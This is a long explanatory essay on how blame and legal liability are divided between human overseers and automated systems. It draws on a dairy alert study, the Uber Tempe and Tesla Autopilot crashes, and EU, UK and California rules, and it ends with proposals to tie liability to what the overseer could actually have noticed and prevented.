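Each tank runs empty 4.8 times a day on average. The control room therefore gets about 144 correct alerts a day and one false alert a month, so 99.975% of alerts are correct. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and a needless check costs 750 because it delays production. Operators estimated that nine times in ten they could tell whether a tank was empty, mainly by remembering when they last filled it.

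Even an operator who thinks the tank still holds milk should obey the alert. False alerts are so rare that the alert is still right 99.775% of the time when he disagrees with it. The expected cost of each choice is then:

- Check the tank: 0.99775 × 750 = 748 shekels
- Flush the tank: 0.00225 × 5,040 = 11 shekels

By these figures, an operator who checked every alert he doubted would make about 390 needless trips a month. Those trips would cost about 290,000 shekels in delays and save about 4,500 shekels' worth of milk and detergent. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert. The alert then determines every choice, so the operator's ResQu score is zero. This score describes an ideal operator. The researchers did not record what the factory's operators actually do.

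### What five employees thought

Douer and colleagues then gave three written scenarios to five employees: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production-line worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer. Each employee rated from 1 to 5 whether the operator in the scenario had acted properly, and from 0 to 100% how responsible he was for the losses.

| Scenario | Loss in shekels | Operator's answer | Supervisor, quality manager and finance chief | Production worker |
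|---|---|---|---|---|
| He flushes a tank filled half an hour earlier | 10,000 | Low responsibility | Full responsibility | Full responsibility |
| He flushes a tank filled some hours earlier | 2,000 | Low responsibility | Partial responsibility | Full responsibility |
| He checks a tank that turns out to be empty | 750 | Low responsibility | Low for the quality manager; the other two held him responsible for the delay | Held him responsible for the delay |

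After the 10,000-shekel loss, four of the five held the operator fully responsible, although he had followed the cheapest policy. Douer and colleagues conclude that outsiders assigned him responsibility he did not have. They compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and overlook their situation.

Even with a ResQu score of zero, the operator could have changed the outcome. The milk would have survived if he had not pressed the button, so the loss depended on him by the but-for test. Whether he had control over it depends on what he could have noticed. A tank of milk lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is suspicious. Using the researchers' cost figures, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%, and someone who knew when the tank was filled could reasonably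 have put the chance higher than that. But the shift supervisor had filled this tank and was away on another task. The operator may not have known when it was filled, and with an alert arriving every ten minutes, he had little reason to ask about this one.

The employees' explanations suggest that they were thinking more about duty than about cause. The supervisor and the two managers faulted the operator for not consulting, and the supervisor said the operator should have called him back. The production worker said that control-room operators are generally responsible for mistakes that stop the line and make extra work for others. None of these answers is a mistaken estimate of influence. The supervisor's answer is closest to a claim about control, because a call to him might have saved the milk.

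The third scenario shows the norm the employees had in mind. The operator ignores the cheapest policy, and the 750-shekel loss happens only because he chose to check. Yet most of the five thought he acted correctly. The quality manager said she always prefers a check when there is any doubt, even at a small cost. So the employees mostly approved of a choice that loses money on average and condemned the one that saves it. They may not have known how rare false alerts are, or they may have been applying a rule of caution that makes sense in most jobs.

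Three employees assigned the operator less responsibility when the loss was 2,000 shekels instead of 10,000, but this is weak evidence that they were reacting to the outcome. In the 2,000-shekel scenario, the tank had held milk for hours, so the alert was more plausible and the operator had less chance of noticing the fault. The employees gave this as their reason. The scenarios would have had to differ only in the size of the loss to show whether it mattered.

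Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. With only one person in each job, it is unclear whether the operator was lenient because he was defending his own kind of work or because he knew how many alerts arrive each day. The supervisor had an interest too, since a supervisor in the story had filled the tank and left the room. Five people are too few to establish how common such judgments are in factories, but their answers show that managers can see a person as fully responsible even when he followed the best available policy. They also explained their reasons, which a rating alone would not reveal.

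### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such an operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator has limited control over the automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

Elish's main examples are two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. The president's commission found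 problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The two pilots' control sticks gave neither any sense of what the other was doing. The nose also rose so far that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct way to recover, the warning came back. French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback from the system. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, and some mentioned only lower down that Airbus had already begun to replace the sensors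 on this type of plane.

Elish accepts that the operators and pilots contributed to both accidents. By the but-for test, the people who blamed them were right that the outcomes depended on them. But the outcomes also depended on the people who designed the control room, postponed repairs or had not yet replaced the sensors, so blaming only the last person to act left out most of the influence. Observers also seem to have overestimated the operators' control, because the instruments hid the problem the operators were supposed to notice.

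Moral crumple zones do not always form. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician quickly typed a certain faulty sequence of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The technicians' typing was a but-for cause of the overdoses, yet the *New York Times* headline named a computer mistake, and patients sued the manufacturer. Apart from patients' reports of pain, the technicians had no way to know what was happening, much like the insurance reviewer who could not spot the 18 errors.

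This suggests that people do excuse someone who plainly could not have noticed the problem. But Elish offers another explanation. The Therac-25 accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the maker, whereas reporters covered Three Mile Island as it happened, when the operators were the most visible people involved. Her evidence is also limited to press coverage and official reports, which do not show how many readers agreed.

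### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in detail, so this is the best-documented case for comparing blame with causal influence.

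According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions each time, so it could not predict that she was crossing. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to then delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and it did not alert Vasquez during that second. After looking down for about five seconds, she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

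The investigators asked what would have happened if either Vasquez or Uber had acted differently:

- **If Vasquez had been watching the road,** she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or soften it.
- **If Uber had left the car's original emergency braking on,** the car would have missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo, which built the car, ran these simulations and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

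By the but-for test, the death probably depended on both. The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that the board voted 3–0 for this finding, while its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, so "probable cause" is not a legal verdict. But the finding does rank the causes, and neither comparison puts Vasquez first. Uber's choice also affected every trip its fleet made, whereas she could affect only her own.

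The NTSB's findings on attention weaken the case for ranking Vasquez first. The board found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars, and supervisors rarely watched the video that would have shown operators using their phones. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, finds the board's conclusion hard to reconcile with this evidence. The counterargument is that nobody can stay alert for hours by willpower, but Vasquez could have left her phone in a bag instead of watching a television show. On this view, she had more control over her distraction than a driver who daydreams.

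Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on her work phone (Newsday, 2023). If so, the company's software would have been part of the distraction. But the NTSB concluded from video and phone records that she had been looking at her personal phone.

Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez very differently. Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", but raised this question of control only about Vasquez. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, long after Uber had settled with Herzberg's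 family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, the prosecutor said that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The defence lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor's argument is about role responsibility and the lawyer's is about causal influence, so both could be right. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the two arguments.

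### The verdict against Tesla

A civil jury divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer in a Florida case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, jurors in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). That left about two-thirds of the responsibility with McGee.

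The jurors, like the readers of the stories about Robyn, the distracted driver, held the driver more responsible than the manufacturer. But their percentages do not measure causal influence. If McGee had watched the road, he would probably have stopped, and if Tesla had designed or marketed Autopilot differently, he might have watched the road. When an outcome required both parties' conduct, the but-for test gives no reason to divide causal influence 67 to 33 rather than any other way. The jurors' figures must also reflect how badly they thought each party had behaved.

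The widely reported $243 million total is an even weaker measure of influence. It consists of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the judge told jurors to set punitive damages high enough to punish Tesla, considering how badly it had behaved, what it knew about the danger and how much money it had. A company could therefore owe most of the money while bearing less than half of the responsibility.

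The jury could consistently find the driver "primarily responsible" and award punitive damages against Tesla, because someone can behave recklessly and still contribute less to an accident than someone else did. Tesla's supporters see a contradiction. In a July 2026 press release, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, the Washington Legal Foundation argues that the punitive award has no legal basis given the finding about the driver. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, would undermine the award if it were correct.

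In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, so the 33% could still change or be thrown out.

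### Cases that nobody judges

Courts see only a small and unusual share of the times a person supervises a machine badly. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, more than five times as long as her last glance before Herzberg's death, and nothing happened. Uber had never reprimanded her, and it had rewarded her performance a few months earlier. She had much the same control on both laps, but only the one that ended in the crash led to a criminal charge.

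Experiments on outcome bias create this difference on purpose, but a court case can't show that the bias affected anyone's judgment. The law makes a death part of the offence of homicide, so prosecutors who charge only the lap that ended in a death are applying the law correctly. Courts also don't hear about operators who catch a machine's mistake in time. A collection of cases therefore has no examples of a human who had control and used it well, and without those we can't tell whether blame rises and falls with control.

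Settlements narrow the sample further. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the Florida trial, according to Electrek (2026), but it usually settles fatal Autopilot cases shortly before a jury would hear them. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), reported another such settlement in September 2026, over a crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in California at about 70 mph, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The terms are confidential, so outsiders don't know how the two sides would have divided the responsibility. Companies presumably settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win, so the existing verdicts may not be typical.

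Even a full trial can't show what would have happened otherwise. The Tempe investigators could simulate a car with working emergency brakes because braking follows known physics. But physics can't settle the crucial question in Florida, which was whether McGee would have bent down for his phone at 62 mph if he had been steering the car himself. If he would not have, Tesla's system influenced the crash partly by changing how he drove. The jurors had to imagine that alternative, as Hitchcock and Knobe think people do whenever they judge a cause.

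## What the findings imply for accountability rules

In the experiments, participants were mostly right about a supervisor's ability to step in, but gave it little weight when they held the supervisor responsible. Lawmakers can leave whoever judges a case afterwards to deal with that gap, or they can settle part of the question in advance. Four laws passed in 2024 and 2025 do some of each.

### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

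The AI Act deals with oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, in two articles. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that the people assigned to oversee a system can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

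These duties cover most of what control requires, but neither article mentions time. Suppose the insurance reviewer's system counts as high-risk. The reviewer could know its limits, have a training certificate and be able to reject any claim with a button, and still have only ten seconds per case. A regulator or court would have to decide whether ten seconds amounts to "necessary support".

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on makers and so deals poorly with over-reliance caused by design and context. It also discusses how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. Knowing that people trust machines too readily would not help the reviewer much anyway, because she still could not read a file in ten seconds.

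For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. If a stadium wrongly bars a visitor after two confirmations, the mistake depended on each person, because either could have stopped it. Kominsky and colleagues' results suggest that observers might still see the second person as less of a cause if the first had broken a rule, for example by confirming the match without checking it.

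Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Even then, a type of system already on the market generally need not meet the requirements until its maker changes the design significantly, so the reviewer's system might be exempt for years. The same regulation softened the duty to train staff, so companies must support their employees' "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level.

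The articles also leave open who is liable when an overseer misses an error.

### Compensation under the product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) answers part of that question. It requires the maker of a defective product, including software, to compensate people the product injures, even if they don't prove that the maker was careless.

The directive treats human error differently depending on who was hurt. If a defect and a third party's mistake cause the harm together, the maker still owes full compensation. If the injured person was at fault, a court may reduce what the maker owes. If these rules had governed the Florida crash and the court had found Autopilot defective, the jury's figure of 33% would not have limited what Tesla owed the two people beside the parked car, because the driver was a third party to their claims. If the driver had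 been injured and had sued, his search for the dropped phone could have reduced his compensation. The directive leaves it to national law whether a maker can later recover money from a third party who was at fault, so a court may still have to divide the loss between them.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A claimant whose bill the insurer wrongly refused to pay could not use it. A claimant who went without treatment and became ill might be able to, and the reviewer's approval would not reduce what the software's maker owed. If the insurer had developed the system for its own use, it would count as the maker.

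A court must also presume a product defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once Article 14 applies, a claimant could therefore argue that a system nobody can effectively oversee is presumed defective, though the maker may rebut the presumption.

The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December. Many are late. By late summer, three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026).

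### The UK's immunity for the person in the driving seat

Of the four laws, the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes furthest towards matching liability to control. It creates a legal role, the user-in-charge, for someone who is in a position to control an authorised self-driving car but is not controlling it. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way it is driven, such as running a red light. The immunity does not cover offences arising from the person's own condition or qualifications, such as being drunk or having no licence.

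The car can issue a "transition demand" for the person to take over. Once the transition period that follows is over, the person loses immunity and is liable like any other driver. Someone who takes over sooner remains immune for a crash that results from what the car did earlier, unless their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Under the Act, the car's behaviour also does not count as the user's "when it is not in fact so brought about", which comes close to writing the but-for test into traffic law.

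Legal responsibility under the Act would often differ from ordinary intuition. Robyn, the distracted driver, would have committed no driving offence in an authorised car that signalled and immediately crashed, yet readers held Robyn more responsible than the car or its maker. A user-in-charge must also have controls within reach, and Arnestad and colleagues found that people blame an owner more when a car has a manual mode.

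How closely the immunity matches a person's actual control depends on the length of the transition period. If the period is too short for someone reading a newspaper to understand what is happening on the road, that person becomes liable before regaining real control. The Act also requires the accused to prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the period had not run out, which could be hard without access to the car's data.

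Luck still affects the penalty. The Act makes it an offence to use a self-driving car in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a careful user "at the moment when the authorised user-in-charge feature in question was engaged". Jurors must judge what the person could have noticed at that moment, which is the right time to judge control. But the maximum sentence for the same conduct is two years in prison if nobody is hurt and life if somebody dies.

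People who supervise a car that needs supervision get no immunity. Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee were both supposed to watch the road, so drivers in their position in Britain would not qualify. Regulations that take effect on 7 January 2027 address one source of confusion by reserving marketing terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for officially listed or authorised vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

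The immunity is still theoretical, because nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government authorises a car. Simmons & Simmons reported in July 2026 that much of the Act still needed secondary legislation, although rules on permits for automated taxi and bus services had taken effect in May. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including the scheme for authorising cars.

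### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, addresses the opposite worry, that companies and users will escape liability by blaming the software. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, what they could foresee and other people's fault.

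The insurance reviewer "used" the AI, so if a claimant sued her, she could not argue that the system refused the claim by itself. She could still argue that she had no way to see the error, because that argument concerns her own control. Jurors may struggle to distinguish the two arguments. People tend to blame the human when a human and a machine have both erred, and a law that rules out the defence that the AI acted by itself might strengthen that tendency. Nobody appears to have tested this.

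### Who judges the human

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who judges the overseer's part |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | The employer, and regulators who inspect it |
| Product liability directive | Covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 | A court, if the injured person was also the user |
| UK immunity | Expected to be usable in the second half of 2027 | Magistrates or a jury, once the immunity has ended |
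| California's Assembly Bill 316 | In force | A civil jury |

Investigators are not in the table because none of these rules governs how they rank causes. But their findings can shape everyone else's view, as happened when the NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash.

Employers may judge overseers more often than courts do, since most errors never lead to a lawsuit. They also have a conflict of interest. Under Article 26 the insurer chooses the reviewer and provides her training and support. It also sets how fast she works, and when a claimant complains, it decides whether the reviewer was careless. In the dairy, too, the supervisor who judged the fictional operator had the same job as the person who had filled the tank and left.

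### Liability only for what the person could have stopped

A direct remedy is to make people liable only for harm they could have noticed and prevented. The reviewer would be liable for the two errors she could spot but not for the other 18.

Beckers and colleagues' results suggest that jurors would not apply this rule unprompted, since participants' views of Robyn's ability barely affected how responsible they held her. A court would therefore need to ask jurors about ability separately and make the answer binding, so that finding "she could not have noticed" rules out holding her responsible. No participant received such an instruction, so its effect on verdicts is an inference.

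The rule must also cover people who cause their own lack of control, as a drunk driver does. Courts can handle this by looking at the last moment when the person had control. For Vasquez, that would be when she chose to have a show playing, if the NTSB was right about the phone. For the reviewer, it might be the day she learned about the ten-second limit and could have objected. Her influence then depends on whether the insurer would have listened.

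Some researchers want to replace such judgments with a calculation. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin propose a scheme for systems that pass only uncertain cases to a human. It sorts harms by whether a human working alone would also have caused them and whether the AI flagged the case. If a human alone would have avoided the harm, they hold the AI and whoever designed the flagging responsible. They do the same if a human alone would also have caused the harm but the AI did not flag the case. A flag would have changed nothing there, but they hold the AI to the standard it ought to meet.

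The scheme fits the reviewer badly. If every case sent to her counts as flagged, she is responsible for exactly the errors that a person with the whole file and plenty of time would also have made, and for none she could have caught.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assign more responsibility to whoever was better able to prevent the harm. In their example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. The first car would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with 0.6, so there was a chance of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 that they would have crashed even if both had braked. For each car, the formula measures how much its failure to brake raised the chance of a crash, first if the other car brakes and then if it does not, and averages the two:

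- First car: ½ × (0.60 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64
- Second car: ½ × (0.20 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.60) = 0.24

The first car gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither.

The same method can be applied to the reviewer, here with invented figures. Suppose the developer skipped a test that would have prevented half of the AI's errors. The reviewer approved everything without looking, and looking would have caught one error in ten. The developer then scores 0.475 per error and the reviewer 0.075. Over 20 errors, the developer is responsible for 9.5, the reviewer for 1.5, and neither of them for the other 9. A longer time limit would have prevented some of those 9, so the calculation should also include the manager who set the limit.

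Mu and Najib do not present their measure as a definition of moral responsibility, and they did not test whether people find its results fair. A court could use it only if someone had measured the probabilities, which is rare. But it shows why a jury's percentages, such as the two-thirds for McGee, are hard to read as shares of influence, since the jurors had no such probabilities to work from.

### Deciding on ability before learning the outcome

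To avoid hindsight bias, an investigation could have one group that doesn't know the outcome decide what the overseer could have noticed. A second group would then decide on blame.

To assess the reviewer, the insurer could mix the 20 harmful files with several hundred harmless ones and give them to other trained reviewers, with ten seconds per file. If they caught about two of the 20, the insurer could hardly expect the original reviewer to have caught more. The harmless files are essential because anyone who receives only the 20 will guess that something went wrong with them. This test would also be fairer than asking an expert who knows about the harm what the reviewer "would or should have seen".

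The evidence for the idea is indirect. Nobes and colleagues showed that an outcome affects how negligent a person seems, but they did not test whether a finding made earlier protects the person from that effect. Beckers and colleagues asked about ability first, and their readers still set the answer aside when they rated responsibility, so asking in that order is not enough.

Workplaces and safety agencies could keep the outcome from the people judging human control more easily than criminal courts could. A jury in a homicide trial knows that someone died before it hears any evidence. In a civil trial over a car crash, a judge could split the trial and let jurors decide first what the driver could have seen, but they would already know from the lawsuit that somebody was hurt.

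### Comparing the case with a harmless one

An investigator can also compare the harmful case with one in which the person did the same thing and no harm resulted. Of these proposals, this one has the most direct experimental support. Most of Kneer and Machery's participants blamed a lucky and an unlucky agent equally when they judged the two together, although the stories did not involve AI.

Real cases often supply the comparison. Vasquez had looked away for longer on an earlier lap without harming anyone. The reviewer approved 980 correct decisions on the same day, using the same button and taking the same ten seconds for each. A manager who wants to discipline her for approving the 20 wrong ones should be able to explain what she did differently, and for the 18 errors she could not spot, she did nothing differently.

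The method removes luck from the judgment, but it does not reveal how much control the person had. A manager could treat both cases equally by punishing both. Showing observers cases in which the person's influence varies may not help much. Tsirtsis and colleagues' observers each watched all 16 car trips and still gave Jane only slightly more responsibility when her decision had caused the trip to fail. However, the observers did not see the trips in pairs, and no study has tested a pair of cases that differ only in how much time the overseer had.

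### Records of time and overrides

Human control would be easier to judge if organisations recorded how long overseers spend on each case and how often they overrule the machine. ProPublica needed internal records to report how quickly Cigna's doctors denied payment requests. The reviewer's log would show 1,000 approvals in 10,000 seconds, an average of ten seconds each, which should be enough to establish that she did not read the files.

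Override rates are harder to interpret. Like ResQu scores, they don't show whether a reviewer checked before agreeing with the AI, or whether her corrections helped. If the insurer rewarded overrides, the reviewer could earn the reward by rejecting claims at random.

The insurer would learn more by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many of them reviewers catch. If the reviewer caught 5 out of 50, her estimated catch rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 22%. Even this small test would distinguish her from the reviewer who has ten minutes per case and catches 80%.

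Existing law requires much less. Article 26 will require deployers to keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months, but the logs will not have to show how long a person looked at each case. Under the product liability directive, a claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. An organisation could therefore lawfully delete the logs long before anyone needs them.

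Records can also hurt the people they describe. An employer might take a ten-second review as evidence that the reviewer rushed, and overlook who set the pace. A log should therefore include the time limit, the workload, and the name of the manager who approved them. Laboratory studies support using these records to measure influence, but no study has tested whether managers or jurors assign blame more accurately when they see them.

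### Making the deployer prove that oversight could work

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. Green also argued that such policies make matters worse by giving officials a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid accountability by pointing to the human. Green proposed instead that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their proposed oversight works, and that the public be able to review and approve that case before the system goes into use.

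Green wrote about governments, but the same duty could apply to an insurer. Before relying on the reviewer as a safeguard, the insurer would have to show that someone in her position catches a useful share of errors at the pace it sets. A catch rate of one in ten would not meet that standard. The insurer could then give her more time, or admit that the system runs without a human safeguard and accept liability for the errors. The second option is sometimes reasonable. In the dairy, having operators check every alert they doubted would have cost far more than the milk saved was worth.

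Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain why regulators may accept weaker evidence than experiments provide. Checklists are simple but may not reveal whether oversight works, while experiments are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting. They add that standards for good oversight are hard to put into measurable terms and that it is unclear when a regulator should repeat a test. A checklist would record that the reviewer has training, authority and a "reject" button, but an experiment would show that she misses 18 of 20 errors. If a new version of the AI made errors that were easier or harder to spot, last year's result would mean little.

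IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams that have to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who has role responsibility but gives no information about control.

The proposed duty to prove effectiveness has not been tested directly, and one experiment suggests that it would not protect overseers by itself. When Reimann and Kneer described a triage system that failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control, participants held the hospital's board and IT staff more responsible but did not hold the nurse less responsible. Proof that the insurer's oversight could never have worked might likewise increase the insurer's blame without reducing the reviewer's. To protect the reviewer, a law would have to excuse her explicitly, as the UK Act excuses the user-in-charge.

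### Should accountability follow influence?

All these proposals assume that a person's accountability should depend on what she could have changed. Critics can object that blame should follow duty instead. The reviewer accepted a job checking decisions, and she signed 1,000 of them. Readers who blamed Robyn gave similar reasons, and so did the dairy's supervisor, who thought the operator should have called him. On this view, they understood the person's influence well enough but were judging whether the person had done their duty.

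This is a strong reply to anyone who treats every blame rating that departs from influence as a mistake, but it is a weaker defence of punishing the reviewer for the 18 errors. The insurer made it impossible for her to catch them, so a duty to do so gives her nothing to act on. Her duty could reasonably include something she was able to do, such as telling her manager that the files need more than ten seconds. If she stayed silent, she might deserve blame for that, but it is a different fault from missing the errors and probably a smaller one.

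The law also makes some people pay regardless of what they could have prevented, as the product liability directive does to manufacturers, with limited exceptions. The usual justification is that a manufacturer can spread the cost across its customers and has a reason to make the next version safer. An insurance company can do the same, but an employee who reviews claims cannot. This suggests treating compensation separately from blame. The insurer could owe money for all 20 errors while the reviewer answers personally for at most two.

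Excusing her would still leave someone to blame. Some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", where a learning system causes harm that no human could have predicted, so nobody can fairly be held responsible. Others, cited in *In the loop, out of sync*, think ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover almost all such cases. Those standards would cover this one, since a manager who allows ten seconds for a file that takes much longer to read can foresee that reviewers will miss errors.

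Another objection is that overseers who expect to be excused will stop paying attention. The experiments on blame can't settle this, because they measured how observers judge, not how overseers behave when the rules change. Faas and colleagues came closer by measuring participants' own sense of responsibility, which fell only when the AI left them a single option, but people who feel responsible may not be vigilant.

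If liability depended on ability, the reviewer would remain liable for the two errors she could catch, so she would still have a reason to use her ten seconds. Liability for the other 18 cannot make her catch them, but it could lead her to reject claims at random to protect herself, or to take another job. The rule is harder to apply when ability depends on effort over several hours. A court that excused drivers altogether because attention drifts would give them less reason to put their phones away.

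Rules that contradict common intuitions may also lose public support. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that when the law assigns responsibility in ways that seem strange to ordinary people, they may see it as arbitrary or unfair and stop respecting and obeying it. Reimann and Kneer want principles of control that take account of how people judge. They base their warning on earlier research on legitimacy. Their own experiments measured judgments of responsibility and did not test trust in the law.

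Most people stop letting luck affect blame when they see the lucky and unlucky cases together, so a rule that ignores luck matches what they think on reflection. People also seem willing to excuse someone who plainly could not have known, as the public did with the technicians who operated the Therac-25. Lawmakers could therefore explain a rule based on ability in terms that most people already accept. Describing the overseer's situation concretely would help, because "she had ten seconds and the error was on page 40" is easier to accept than "she lacked effective control".

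The intuition that someone with a steering wheel or an "approve" button must answer for the result may be harder to change. Once authorised cars are on the road in Britain, the test will come when one kills somebody and, because of the immunity, the person behind the wheel has committed no driving offence.
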